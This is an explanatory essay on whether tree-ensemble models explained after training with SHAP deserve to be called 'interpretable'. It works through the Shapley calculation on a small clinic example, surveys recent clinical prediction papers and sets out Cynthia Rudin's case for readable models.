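# Explainable or interpretable: what to call black-box models that come with SHAP explanations

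## Readable models, black boxes and what SHAP computes

A predictive model in machine learning is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and applies to new ones, for example to estimate the chance that a patient will die in hospital or that a borrower will default. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others have thousands of branching steps. For the complicated ones, researchers have built methods that summarise, after training, how much each input, or fact about a case, moved the prediction. One of the most popular is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which splits a prediction into one number per input. Researchers disagree about what to call a complicated model that comes with such a summary. Many call it "interpretable", some allow only "explainable", and some doubt that either word describes a model.

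A cancer study from March 2026 is typical of the disputed practice. In *Interpretable machine-learning prediction of severe myelosuppression in colorectal cancer patients receiving chemotherapy*, Ding, Peng and colleagues (2026) set out to predict which patients would suffer a dangerous fall in blood counts after their next cycle of treatment. They had records of 987 patients, 306 of whom had suffered one. From 29 candidate inputs they kept nine, including white blood cell count, platelet count, age and the number of earlier cycles. They trained five kinds of model on 691 patients and compared them on the other 296, mainly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who goes on to have the problem above a random patient who does not. XGBoost, which builds large collections of decision trees, scored 0.906, slightly above another tree collection (0.905) and well above a single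 decision tree (0.839) and logistic regression (0.809). The team then ran SHAP on the XGBoost model, included the plots in the paper, and concluded that they had developed a "high-performing and interpretable model". In their methods section they name SHAP as their way of assessing interpretability, so their claim that the model is interpretable rests on the SHAP plots.

Other teams also choose a model for its accuracy first and explain it afterwards. Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, compared five algorithms on 51,598 intensive care admissions, applied SHAP to the XGBoost model and described the result as an "interpretable machine learning framework". *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, on sepsis with kidney injury, applies SHAP to XGBoost with the stated aim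 of overcoming the "black-box" limitation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Air Pollution and Respiratory Health Prediction* (2026) remarks that researchers often apply SHAP only after settling on a single best-performing model.

### Three readable models and one black box

A sparse linear score, which uses few inputs, is the simplest kind of model to read. Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, with five terms that predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. The terms include one point for being 18 to 24 at release, one point for having at least two prior arrests, and minus one point for being 40 or older. Someone released at 22 with exactly two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, scores 2, which a table converts into a risk of 73.1%. An algorithm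 chose the terms and points, but anyone can do the sum by hand and see which factors it leaves out.

A small decision tree makes predictions through a series of questions rather than by adding up points. For example, a hypothetical clinic might use one to predict a patient's risk of an illness from whether the patient smokes and whether the patient has high blood pressure. The tree branches first on smoking and then on blood pressure, which gives four end points, or leaves. The predicted risk is 10% for a patient with neither, 20% for a non-smoker with high blood pressure, 30% for a smoker with normal blood pressure, and 60% for a patient with both. Those four predictions define the whole model. It contains an interaction, which means that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Smoking adds 20 percentage points to the predicted risk when blood pressure is normal and 40 when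 it is high.

An additive model cannot represent that interaction, because its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. A person can draw each function as a curve, then work out a prediction by reading one value from each curve and adding them up. The curves can have any shape (risk might stay flat with age until fifty and then climb), and if they are all straight lines, the model is a linear score. An additive model for the clinic could start at 10, add 20 for smoking and add 10 for high blood pressure. It would match the tree for three of the four kinds of patient, but for a patient with both it would predict 40, because no term in the sum depends on both inputs.

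These three are readable models, meaning that a person can inspect and follow the full calculation without a second tool. The literature also calls them inherently interpretable, transparent or glass-box models. Readability depends on size as well as type. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can be expected to understand a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, even if every weight is visible. A tree with ten thousand leaves would be just as hard to understand. Researchers have not agreed on the size at which a model stops being readable, though Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once.

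Each tree in a boosted tree ensemble is as readable as the clinic's tree. It sorts the case into one of its leaves, each leaf has a score, and the ensemble's prediction is the sum of the scores from all the trees (Chen and Guestrin, 2016, *XGBoost*). The program adds trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error, and usually shrinks each tree's scores so that no single tree has much influence. The cancer model has 200 trees, each up to four questions deep, so it can have up to 3,200 leaves, 16 per tree, and one patient's prediction can take up to 800 comparisons. This is small by the standards of the field. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019, *Explainable AI for Trees*) used 6,765 trees of depth four to predict deaths among participants in a United States health survey.

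A sum of trees is an additive model if each tree asks only one question, because one can add all the trees that ask about age into a single curve and do the same for every other input. Trees four questions deep can't be separated by input in this way, so their sum is not an additive model. Each tree may combine four inputs, and the same input appears in many trees with different cut-offs and alongside different inputs. One can print the path a patient took through every tree, but Lundberg and colleagues call that unhelpful for models built from many trees. This seems right, since the printout for one cancer patient would contain 200 short paths and 200 numbers.

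So people call the ensemble a black box, although no part of it is hidden. Rudin applies the term both to models too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary models that outsiders cannot inspect. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is proprietary, but Rudin reads its documentation as indicating that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The cancer model is public but too complicated to comprehend. Ding and colleagues supply the source code of their risk calculator, and people who download it may still be unable to follow what it does.

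### Explaining a model after training

Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the same contrast in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that an ensemble or a deep neural network is too hard to understand and needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. This is post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the predictions of a trained model. Rudin also describes it as a second model that explains the first, but she objects to it.

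An earlier method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It makes many altered copies of one case, runs the black box on all of them, and fits a small linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. For a patient predicted to have flu, sneezing and headache might count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue against it.

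LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, since each gives every input a number for its share in a prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, have a common form. Each explains a prediction as a constant plus one number per input,

prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

and the methods differ in how they arrive at the numbers. In SHAP, φ₀ is the average prediction, and the other terms divide the gap between that average and the prediction for the case at hand. To divide the gap, Lundberg and Lee borrowed a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The inputs take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings.

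### The Shapley formula

An input's Shapley value measures how much the expected prediction for one case changes when that input becomes known. The size of the change can depend on which inputs were already known, so the Shapley value is the average change over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

In symbols, let N be the set of all n inputs, and let A be any group of inputs that leaves out input i. Then

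φᵢ = Σ over all A ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The second bracket is the change from adding input i to the group A. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of input orders in which the members of A come before i and all the other inputs come after. There are n! possible orders, and |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! of them meet this condition.

That leaves v, the value function, which gives the model's prediction when only some of the inputs are known. A trained model normally needs all of its inputs, so someone has to decide how to fill in the missing ones. Lundberg and Lee define v(A) as the expected prediction given the known values. To make this easier to compute, they allow an approximation that treats the inputs as independent and fills the gaps with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values. When inputs are correlated, the two versions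 can give different SHAP values for the same model and patient.

The clinic's tree is small enough to work through. Suppose that half of all patients smoke, half have high blood pressure, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations accounts for a quarter of patients. Let S stand for smoking and H for high blood pressure. For a patient with both, whose predicted risk is 60, the value function has four entries.

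- Nothing known: v(∅) = (10 + 30 + 20 + 60) / 4 = 30, the average prediction.
- Only S known: blood pressure is high half the time, so v(S) = (30 + 60) / 2 = 45.
- Only H known: the patient smokes half the time, so v(H) = (20 + 60) / 2 = 40.
- Both known: v(S, H) = 60.

Two inputs can come in two orders. With smoking first, the expected risk goes from 30 to 45 and then to 60, so smoking gets 15 and blood pressure gets 15. With blood pressure first it goes from 30 to 40 and then to 60, so blood pressure gets 10 and smoking gets 20. Each order has a weight of one half (in the formula, 0! × 1! / 2! and 1! × 0! / 2!), and so

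φ(S) = ½ (45 − 30) + ½ (60 − 40) = 7.5 + 10 = 17.5

φ(H) = ½ (40 − 30) + ½ (60 − 45) = 5 + 7.5 = 12.5

The two add up to 30, which is the patient's 60 minus the average of 30. The 17.5 is smoking's share of that difference, rather than the amount the predicted risk would fall if this patient did not smoke, which is 40 points.

The same steps for the other three kinds of patient fill in this table.

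| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of smoking status | SHAP value of blood pressure | Sum (risk minus 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | +17.5 | +12.5 | +30 |
| Smoker, normal blood pressure | 30 | +12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Non-smoker, high blood pressure | 20 | −17.5 | +7.5 | −10 |
| Neither | 10 | −12.5 | −7.5 | −20 |

SHAP also assigns a value to the absence of a risk factor, because knowing that a patient does not smoke changes the expected prediction. The smoker with normal blood pressure, whose predicted risk is exactly average, still has two sizeable SHAP values that cancel each other out.

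Without averaging over the orders, the figures can depend on how a tree is drawn. Lundberg and colleagues describe an older, unpublished shortcut by Saabas that uses only the order in which the tree splits on its inputs. Applied to the clinic's tree, it would give the patient with both risk factors 15 for smoking and 15 for blood pressure. If the tree were redrawn with blood pressure at the top and every prediction unchanged, the figures would be 20 for smoking and 10 for blood pressure. The Shapley values are the same for both drawings. In the clinic's additive model, smoking gets 10 and blood pressure gets 5 in either order. The order matters in the tree because the two risk factors interact; in other data, correlation between inputs can also make it matter.

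Lundberg and Lee justify the choice of Shapley's rule by three properties. Local accuracy means that the numbers add up to the prediction, as they do in every row of the table. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every group of other inputs, its number must not go down. Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that have these three properties and a fourth, symmetry, by which two inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal numbers. Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry was redundant and claimed uniqueness from the first three alone. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample and shows that symmetry is needed. Adding it changes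 no SHAP values, because Shapley values are already symmetric, but the uniqueness claim then depends on an assumption that most users haven't read. The uniqueness also holds only for a given value function, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to use.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. The nine inputs in the cancer study form 512 groups, which is manageable, but the 79 inputs in the health survey form about 6 × 10²³. For models in general, software therefore estimates SHAP values from a sample of the groups. For tree models, the TreeExplainer algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in a practical time. They estimated that low-variance sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations on their kidney disease data, and more than three years for a version that separates out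 interactions. Having a fast, exact method for the most popular models on tabular data surely helped to make SHAP a routine step in papers like the one on chemotherapy.

### What the plots show

Applied papers seldom show the formula and instead present three or four standard plots, all of which display numbers like those in the table.

A waterfall plot explains one case. It starts at the average prediction, labelled E[f(X)], and each row moves the running total left or right by one input's SHAP value until the total reaches the prediction for this case, f(x). For the patient with both risk factors, the total would go from 30 to 42.5 to 60. The two labels are easy to mix up. When Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, had ChatGPT describe such plots in plain language, ChatGPT sometimes confused the labels, and they had to add the definitions to the prompt.

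Readers can also misread the units of SHAP values. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, uses percentages in its example, where a patient's risk is 15% rather than the average 10% because of +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. But according to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the default unit for XGBoost classifiers is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which the model converts to a probability only at the end. A change of one log-odds unit has no fixed size in percentage points. In Rudin's prison score, for example, each point is worth one log-odds unit. Going from 1 point to 2 raises the risk from 50.0% to 73.1%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it from 88.1% to 95.3%.

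SHAP's *beeswarm plot* covers a whole dataset, with a row for each input and a dot in each row for every case. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the value of the input itself. The clinic's smoking row would have smokers in one colour at +12.5 and +17.5 and non-smokers in another at −12.5 and −17.5. In the cancer study, the dots for patients with low white cell counts lie on the side of higher predicted risk.

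The bar chart reduces each row to the mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of an input's contribution, ignoring its sign. For the clinic, this is 15 for smoking and 10 for blood pressure. Statements that one input is "the most important" are based on these figures. Ding and colleagues ranked white cell count first of nine inputs, followed by number of chemotherapy cycles and a score for how well the patient copes with daily life, with diabetes last. A small effect on everybody and a large effect on a few people can produce the same average, so Lundberg and colleagues recommend the beeswarm. In their health survey, many medical tests had long tails of dots to the right because the results hardly affected the predicted risk of death for most people but raised it greatly for a few.

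Many papers add a dependence plot, which plots an input's value against its SHAP value, with a dot for each case. Ding and colleagues used these plots to report that predicted risk rose sharply once the white cell count fell below about 3.5 × 10⁹ per litre. When patients with the same input value have different SHAP values, the dots spread vertically, which is a sign of interaction. A dependence plot would show this spread for the clinic's smokers, whose SHAP values for smoking are 12.5 and 17.5. The interaction would not be visible in their waterfall plots, because each gives a single number for smoking that combines its separate effect with its part in the interaction.

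### Three questions about the label

Ding and colleagues offer 200 trees and a set of plots. People arguing about what to call the combination tend to treat several questions as one.

Whether to call the model "interpretable" depends on whether the word describes only the trees or the trees together with the plots. Rudin would reserve it for models whose form makes them understandable. Lundberg and colleagues apply it wherever "we can understand how the model uses the input features", so they can describe improving a model's interpretability without changing the model.

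A black-box model that nobody can read could still deserve to be called "explainable" if SHAP gives a good account of its predictions. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) discusses an example from the TreeExplainer work, in which a predicted mortality rate of 4 is broken down into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. The survey objects that a user who sees only these four numbers cannot tell why they are right, what they mean in medicine, or why it makes sense to add them, and so has a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction. This is a little harsh on SHAP, because its numbers do have an exact meaning, as the clinic example shows. But each number is a change in the expected prediction, averaged over the orders in which features can be added, and a doctor looking at a waterfall plot is unlikely to have that in mind.

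The choice of word matters because readers may understand "interpretable" in a paper's title differently. A hospital committee could easily take it to mean that its doctors can check how the model reached a patient's score. With the chemotherapy model, the doctors could check the nine inputs and look at the plots, but they would have to trust the software for the calculation itself.

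## How applied papers use the two labels

Many clinical prediction papers follow the same design as the chemotherapy study. A team starts with a table of patient records, shortens a long list of candidate inputs, and trains between five and ten algorithms on part of the data. It compares them on the rest and keeps the best, usually an ensemble of decision trees. It then runs SHAP on that model and presents the plots as an answer to the complaint that such models are black boxes.

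Four papers from 2025 and 2026 apply this design to different problems. In *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) sought to determine who should get a colonoscopy first in a Chinese screening programme with limited capacity. In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would be dead or dependent on others three months after a bleed in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied falls among older hospital patients in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls*. In *Web-based machine learning application for interpretable prediction of prolonged length of stay*, Yasheng, Yusufu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which patients would stay unusually long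 in hospital after surgery on the lower spine.

| Study | Cases | Inputs kept | Algorithms compared | Model kept | Explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 4,108 | 21 | 9 | LightGBM | SHAP and LIME |
| Luo and colleagues | 254 | 14 | 10 | Random forest | SHAP |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,026 | 8 | 7 | Gradient boosting machine | SHAP |
| Yasheng and colleagues | 540 | 9 | 8 | Random forest | SHAP and LIME |

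All four chosen models are collections of decision trees. LightGBM and the gradient boosting machine are boosted ensembles like XGBoost, while a random forest trains its trees separately and combines their predictions. Each study chose its model by some measure of accuracy. In the polyp study, XGBoost had the highest AUC, 0.672, but Ye and colleagues preferred LightGBM for its recall. It identified 65% of the people who had polyps, and they wanted to miss as few as possible.

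All four teams chose their model before running SHAP, which could hardly have influenced the choice because it can be run on any of the candidates. But some candidates were much easier to read than others. All four teams trained a logistic regression, which a person can follow if it has few enough inputs, and three also trained a single decision tree. In the brain haemorrhage study, the regression had an AUC of 0.806 and the random forest 0.809, a difference that was not statistically significant. The regression identified 59% of the patients with poor outcomes and the forest 47%, though with so few patients that gap could also be chance. On those figures, Luo and colleagues could have kept the regression, which would have needed much less explanation.

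### What the papers call interpretable

In these papers, "interpretable" refers to different things, sometimes within a single paper. Ye and colleagues conclude that they have built a "scalable, interpretable triage tool". They write in their methods section that people often criticise machine learning models as "black boxes", and that they applied SHAP "to address this limitation and enhance clinical trust". But they also reduced the list of inputs partly to "improve interpretability", and when two inputs were strongly correlated, they kept the one with greater "clinical interpretability" or the stronger link to polyps. The word therefore covers having fewer inputs, having inputs that doctors recognise, and having SHAP plots, and someone who reads only the title can't tell which is meant.

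Luo and colleagues call their model an "interpretable CT radiomics-based random forest model". Radiomics turns a scan into hundreds of numerical measurements. They also describe SHAP as an "interpretable artificial intelligence method" and credit it with "resolving the interpretability bottleneck" of complex tree models. Their inputs add a difficulty that the polyp study doesn't have, because eight of the 14 are wavelet features, statistics that software computes from a CT image after a mathematical filter has separated coarse detail from fine. A SHAP plot can show a doctor that one of these features raised a patient's predicted risk, but the doctor would still need someone to explain what the feature measures. The same would be true of a logistic regression on the same inputs. Luo and colleagues are careful in other respects, stating that SHAP "does not infer causality" and that the model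 is not ready for clinical use.

The spinal surgery paper has both "interpretable prediction" and "explainable AI" in its title, and "interpretable model" among its keywords. When Yasheng and colleagues introduce their eight algorithms, they describe logistic regression as "easy to understand and interpret" and warn that a random forest can be difficult to interpret, because its answer is a vote among many trees. The random forest performed best, with an AUC of 0.83 on the test data, and they used SHAP and LIME "to improve the interpretability of the model". They use the term first for models that people can read and later for a model that comes with an explanation, without noting the change.

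Yang and colleagues make a more modest claim. Neither label appears in their title, and in the abstract they mostly use a verb, writing that they "interpreted" the model with SHAP. They too credit logistic regression with "high interpretability", although they also describe SHAP as making models "more interpretable and applicable". They end the abstract by claiming that SHAP "enhanced its integration into clinical workflows". The study used past records, so this is presumably something they expect rather than something they observed in clinical use.

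The verb "interpret" may help explain how the adjective "interpretable" spreads. Researchers who have spent weeks interpreting a model with SHAP will naturally feel that the model is interpretable. But a reader is likely to take the word as describing a property of the model that holds for anyone who uses it, rather than something the researchers did.

Papers on sepsis offer two more wordings. *Harness machine learning for multiple prognoses prediction in sepsis patients* says that SHAP "enhanced" the model's interpretability, which treats interpretability as a matter of degree and leaves open how interpretable the model was before. *Supervised Machine Learning Models for Predicting Sepsis-Associated Liver Injury* uses SHAP to interpret "the contributions of each feature", though it adds that this increases trust in the model's decisions.

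How much an applied paper claims depends on its wording. Saying that SHAP gives the contribution of each input is close to a plain description of the calculation, and even a critic such as Rudin could accept it if readers knew how SHAP defines a contribution. Calling a prediction interpretable is a somewhat stronger claim, that a person can understand why one patient received one score. Calling the model interpretable is the strongest claim, and Rudin would reject it for a random forest. A journal could settle some of the dispute by asking authors to apply "interpretable" to the prediction instead of the model, with no change to the analysis.

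Applied authors seldom rely on any distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable", so swapping one for the other would make little difference. The polyp paper has "interpretable" in its title and "explainability" among its keywords. Frasca, La Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and interpretable artificial intelligence in medicine*, observe that people use the words interchangeably. To separate them, they define interpretability as the degree to which a person can see cause and effect inside a system and predict what a changed input would do, and explainability as the ability to give understandable reasons for particular decisions.

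The review has trouble using the two labels consistently. It first divides models into interpretable ones, such as linear regression and decision trees, and non-interpretable ones, such as random forests and deep learning. On the next page it lists SHAP and LIME under "a posteriori explainability and interpretability techniques", its name for post hoc methods. These uses are consistent only if a model can remain non-interpretable after an interpretability technique is applied to it. Some researchers would accept that, but the papers on polyps and brain haemorrhage don't use the word that way.

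### How common the practice is

Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year count of papers that pair SHAP with "interpretable" or "explainable" in the title or abstract. Existing counts measure related quantities, and the conclusions they support depend heavily on how their compilers searched.

Several counts of papers combine the two words, so their totals can't show which one is gaining. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) had collected 3,867 papers before following citations, using keywords that included "explainability", "interpretability", "interpretable model" and "feature attribution". Frasca and colleagues' count of 448 medical articles from the databases Scopus and Web of Science has the same limitation, although they report "exponential growth" over the previous decade.

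The best evidence for the timing of that growth comes from Malinverno, Barros and colleagues (2023), who extracted biomedical papers on explainable AI from the PubMed database and sorted 1,603 of them by hand. They fitted a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the publication rate and found one at the beginning of 2020. They suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic could have driven it by accelerating an existing trend. But SHAP had been available since 2017, and its fast version for tree models appeared in 2019, so researchers would have been taking up the new tools around then even without the pandemic.

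*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, April 2026) reviews 36 studies from 2020 to 2025. SHAP appeared in 21 of them, Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps over images, in about 12, and LIME in about 11. Heat maps were most common in medical imaging, while SHAP and LIME were most common in diagnosis and rehabilitation, where data are more often tabular. In business research, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) covers 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME.

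*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for papers in which scientists explained a model in order to learn about nature. A Scopus search for papers that mentioned explainable artificial intelligence, SHAP or interpretable machine learning together with a scientific field such as chemistry or medicine returned 1,151 articles. A language model screened the abstracts and passed 111, which the team checked by hand. In 56 papers, researchers had used explanations to form new scientific hypotheses, and 39 of those (70%) used SHAP to do so.

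The 70% is probably somewhat too high, because "SHAP" was a search term and "LIME" was not, which gave papers that used SHAP an extra way into the sample. The figure of 56 may be too low, because the language model could have discarded papers that belonged. Rawal and colleagues therefore treat 56 out of 1,151, or 4.9%, as a lower bound. They calculate that the true share could be as high as 49% if the language model was wrong about the papers it rejected as often as about those it passed. They say they did not aim for a thorough review, and their paper also introduces and argues for a rival to SHAP. Still, only a large error would overturn the finding that SHAP is the usual choice for this purpose.

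All of these searches began with papers about explanation, so they can show how often researchers who explain a model choose SHAP, but not how often researchers who build a model explain it at all. A review of kidney disease research provides evidence on the second question. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus for studies that applied machine learning to chronic kidney disease, whether or not they mentioned explanation. Of the 169 studies they included, only 16 reported any explicit approach to explainability or interpretability. Five of these used SHAP alone, two used SHAP with LIME, one reported feature importance only, and eight used other methods, including models that were interpretable by design.

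So about one study in 24 in this field used SHAP, which is fewer than the four papers above might suggest. The figure may not carry over to other diseases. Sixty of the kidney studies used a single public dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it, often to try out new algorithms, and a team doing that has less reason to worry about what doctors will accept. Suleiman and colleagues also relied on one database.

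The 153 are not all black boxes, either. Suleiman and colleagues coded a study as having no explicit method if it reported none, but 34 of the 169 studies tested logistic regression and 24 tested decision trees. Some of those models may have been readable, and their authors may have seen no need to say so. A count of explanation methods misses such models, as it misses risk scores that doctors add up by hand without calling them explainable.

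The kidney review also gives yearly totals for all its studies, not only those with explanations: 7 in 2021, 19 in 2022, 31 in 2023, 44 in 2024, 50 in 2025, and 18 in 2026 up to the search on 3 August. Because output grew about sevenfold from 2021 to 2025, the number of papers with SHAP plots would have multiplied even if the share of authors who used SHAP had stayed the same. Rising counts of "interpretable" papers are therefore weak evidence that the habit is becoming more common, unless someone also counts the papers without the word.

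### Why the label spreads

The best-documented reason for running SHAP is authors' own stated belief that doctors won't use a model they can't question. Luo and colleagues write that the black-box nature of most models "severely hinders clinical translation". Yang and colleagues complain that few earlier studies of falls explained their predictions, which limited the models' practical value. According to *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models*, the growing complexity of medical prediction models "drives the urge" to open them up. This is only an opinion, but it agrees with what the applied authors say. None of this explains why they call the result "interpretable", and there is less evidence about that choice.

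Convenience is surely one reason applied papers train black-box models and explain them afterwards. According to Caterson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence XAI in electronic health record research*, post hoc methods that work with any model are preferable because researchers can choose whichever model they want and don't have to alter it. Caterson adds that readable alternatives, such as additive models, have a reputation for weaker predictions, so researchers don't see them as viable for now. Frasca and colleagues likewise state that black-box models perform better. Whether or not this belief is right, it makes the post hoc design look like the only sensible one, because a team that holds it expects to lose accuracy with a readable model.

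Adding SHAP explanations to a paper takes very little work, because TreeExplainer is fast and the standard plots are ready for publication. These plots are now so familiar that Rawal and colleagues promote their own method partly by pointing out that its results can be shown in the same plots. They also note that researchers have cited SHAP and LIME more than 100,000 times in total. Many authors probably adopt the vocabulary along with the tool, though this is only a guess. If the papers they learned from call a model with SHAP plots interpretable, they have little reason to define the word.

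Rawal and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency recommends measures such as SHAP and LIME for reviewing and monitoring black-box models. Joint principles from the agency and the United States Food and Drug Administration list interpretability and explainability as good practice but don't prescribe a method. Any influence of this regulatory guidance on the four example papers is conjecture, because the guidance concerns the development of medicines, whereas the papers are about screening, stroke care, falls and surgery. Reporting guidelines for prediction models are more directly relevant. Luo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both say that they followed one (TRIPOD), though neither team gives it as the reason for using SHAP.

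Peer reviewers may push in the same direction. A referee might ask an XGBoost paper's authors to address the black box, and they might add a SHAP plot because it takes an afternoon. Referees' reports are mostly private, so the evidence for this is anecdotal, and nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

Some of the growth may come from formulaic papers. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined publications based on 36 health datasets and found signs that paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for sale, had exploited nine of them. Papers based on those nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted, and formulaic titles became more common. One of the nine is MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records often used to build prediction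 models for intensive care. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* reports a similar rise in formulaic papers based on NHANES, an American health survey, from an average of 4 a year between 2014 and 2021 to 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. These totals are not evidence against any individual paper, and the four example papers used records from their authors' own hospitals or screening programme.

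The totals also don't establish a link with SHAP. The most clearly described template has nothing to do with machine learning. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues studied papers based on CDC WONDER, a collection of American public health data. The number of these papers grew from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. All 40 papers in a random sample they read used Joinpoint regression, a statistical method that finds the years in which a trend changes direction. The 40 papers also had nearly identical paragraphs on their limitations, although their author lists were completely different.

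A template can evidently spread a method and its stock phrases through a literature within a few years. Something similar may have happened with SHAP and the sentence about black boxes, but honest researchers who copy a respected design would also write similar papers. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to check whether SHAP and the word "interpretable" appear more often in prediction papers on the nine exploited datasets than in those on other data.

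## The strict view: only a model readable on its own is interpretable

On the strict view, adding explanations to a finished black box can't make it interpretable, because "interpretable" describes the model itself and SHAP doesn't change the model. The best-known defender of this view is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Her case against explaining black boxes mainly concerns high-stakes decisions, such as parole or medical treatment, and finding faults in a model or its data.

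### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" in its usual sense, to mean a separate model that aims to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that such a model must get that behaviour wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, people could use the readable explanation instead.

Suppose the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A judge looking at one defendant can't tell whether this case belongs to the other 10%. Rudin concludes that the judge can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either. When a prediction looks odd, either model could be at fault, so there are two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

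An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The linear model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history correlate with race in all of her datasets. A linear approximation could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it.

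Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a neural network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare this to an estate agent who says that a house's price came from its roof and backyard but doesn't explain how.

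Rudin also has practical objections to COMPAS. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges must somehow take into account themselves, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 answers, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. This second objection is to long forms, and it is weaker against the chemotherapy model, which has only nine inputs, so about 9% of its forms would contain an error at the same rate.

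Finally, the strict view holds that these risks are usually unnecessary, because a readable model of equal accuracy often exists. Rudin says she has yet to see a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. The 2021 survey restates her argument as the principle that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models "if possible" rather than black boxes with explanations.

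In a footnote, Rudin and colleagues exclude SHAP and LIME from the survey, arguing that a readable model already shows which inputs it uses and how. The clinic's decision tree supports this, since its four predictions are easier to understand than the SHAP values that summarise them. But the argument shows only that readable models don't need SHAP, not whether SHAP is good enough for a model that nobody can read.

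### The Rashomon set

Rudin argues that a readable model may exist even when the best performer is an ensemble of 200 trees. Her argument relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, as often happens. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is all models of a given kind whose performance is within a chosen margin of the best one's.

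Suppose a second clinic has records of 400 patients, 100 for each combination of two risk factors, high blood pressure and smoking. The illness affected 10 patients with neither risk factor, 52 with only high blood pressure, 54 who only smoked, and 80 with both. A yes-or-no rule must predict "ill" or "well" for each of the four groups, so there are 16 possible rules. The best four rules are these.

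| Predict illness for | Mistakes in 400 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with at least one risk factor | 124 | 31% |
| Anyone who smokes | 128 | 32% |
| Anyone with high blood pressure | 132 | 33% |
| Only patients with both | 136 | 34% |

Each of the other 12 rules makes at least 184 mistakes, an error rate of 46%. If the chosen distance is three percentage points, the Rashomon set consists of the four rules in the table. Two of them use only one input each and perform almost equally well, but they give different predictions for half of the patients. The best rule needs both inputs, but a doctor who will accept four more mistakes in 400 needs to ask only about smoking.

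Real Rashomon sets can be far larger. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a set must contain a simpler model that is about as accurate as the best one. Its main idea is that simple models often approximate complex ones well. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, a set large enough to contain many different complex models will also contain some simple ones.

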